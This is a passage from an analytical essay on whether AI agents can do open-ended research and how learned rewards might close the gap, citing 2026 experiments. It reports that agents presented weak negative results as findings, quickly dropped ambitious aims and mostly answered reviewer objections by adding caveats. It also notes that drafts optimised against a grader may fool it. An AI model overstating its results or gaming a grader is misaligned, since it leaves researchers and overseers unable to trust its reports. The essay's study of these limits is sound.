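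The Dwarkesh Podcast essay proposes two ways to learn more from scarce experience. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model first works on a real task and gathers information in its context. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes similar predictions without that context. This method needs no score for the outcome, but it assumes that the model drew the right lessons during the session. In the second method, which Patel calls "dreaming", the model builds a simulation of its situation and practises in it. MuZero does something similar when it searches inside a learned model of a game, but a company would be far harder to simulate accurately. The essay gives no results for either method on long projects.

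### The "growing chasm"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing and full internet access. The two papers' own authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

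They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but soon ruled those ideas out using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left more than half the model budget unspent, and exceeded the paper's length limit. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, failed in nearly all the same ways.

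In a larger test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents received a published paper with its code and data and had to write a follow-up in a direction set by a scientist. Nine frontier agents produced 135 papers, and none met all three of the benchmark's conditions.

These results are good evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require running the same open-ended test on successive models. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and newer models have come out since. Their reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who summarize the study in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and say they sought out collaborators who don't all share it.

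The same experiment gives some support to those who expect learned rewards to close the gap. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews were therefore a usable judgement of quality, and RL could reward agents for fixing the faults they identified. Learned graders also helped DeepSeekMath-V2 reach gold-medal level on contest proofs in ordinary language, which lacked an exact checker too. The rubrics in *Into the Unknown* could also serve as a reward, since an evaluation took about 28 minutes on average, compared with more than 14 hours to produce a paper.

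But a reviewer that finds the faults in an ordinary draft may miss them in a draft optimised to score well with it, a problem Gao and colleagues measured. Repeated attempts are also expensive. A small GRPO group of eight attempts at one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions would cost up to $24,000 in model use. Learned rewards will probably narrow the gap where a grader can keep improving and attempts are cheap, but research projects that take weeks are a much harder case.

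By November, Patel expected AI to close the gap by first automating AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research is unusually suited to current models because its results can be measured. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, whereas a mathematician wants new concepts as well as proofs. He also cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. If automated research found a way to learn from far fewer attempts, the limits he described in June would matter much less.

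AI as Normal Technology also expects rapid progress on measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress overall. The disagreement is largely about how much of AI research consists of checkable tasks, which neither side has measured. If AI made half the work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go only about twice as fast, compared with about 50 times as fast if AI sped up 99% of the work by the same amount.
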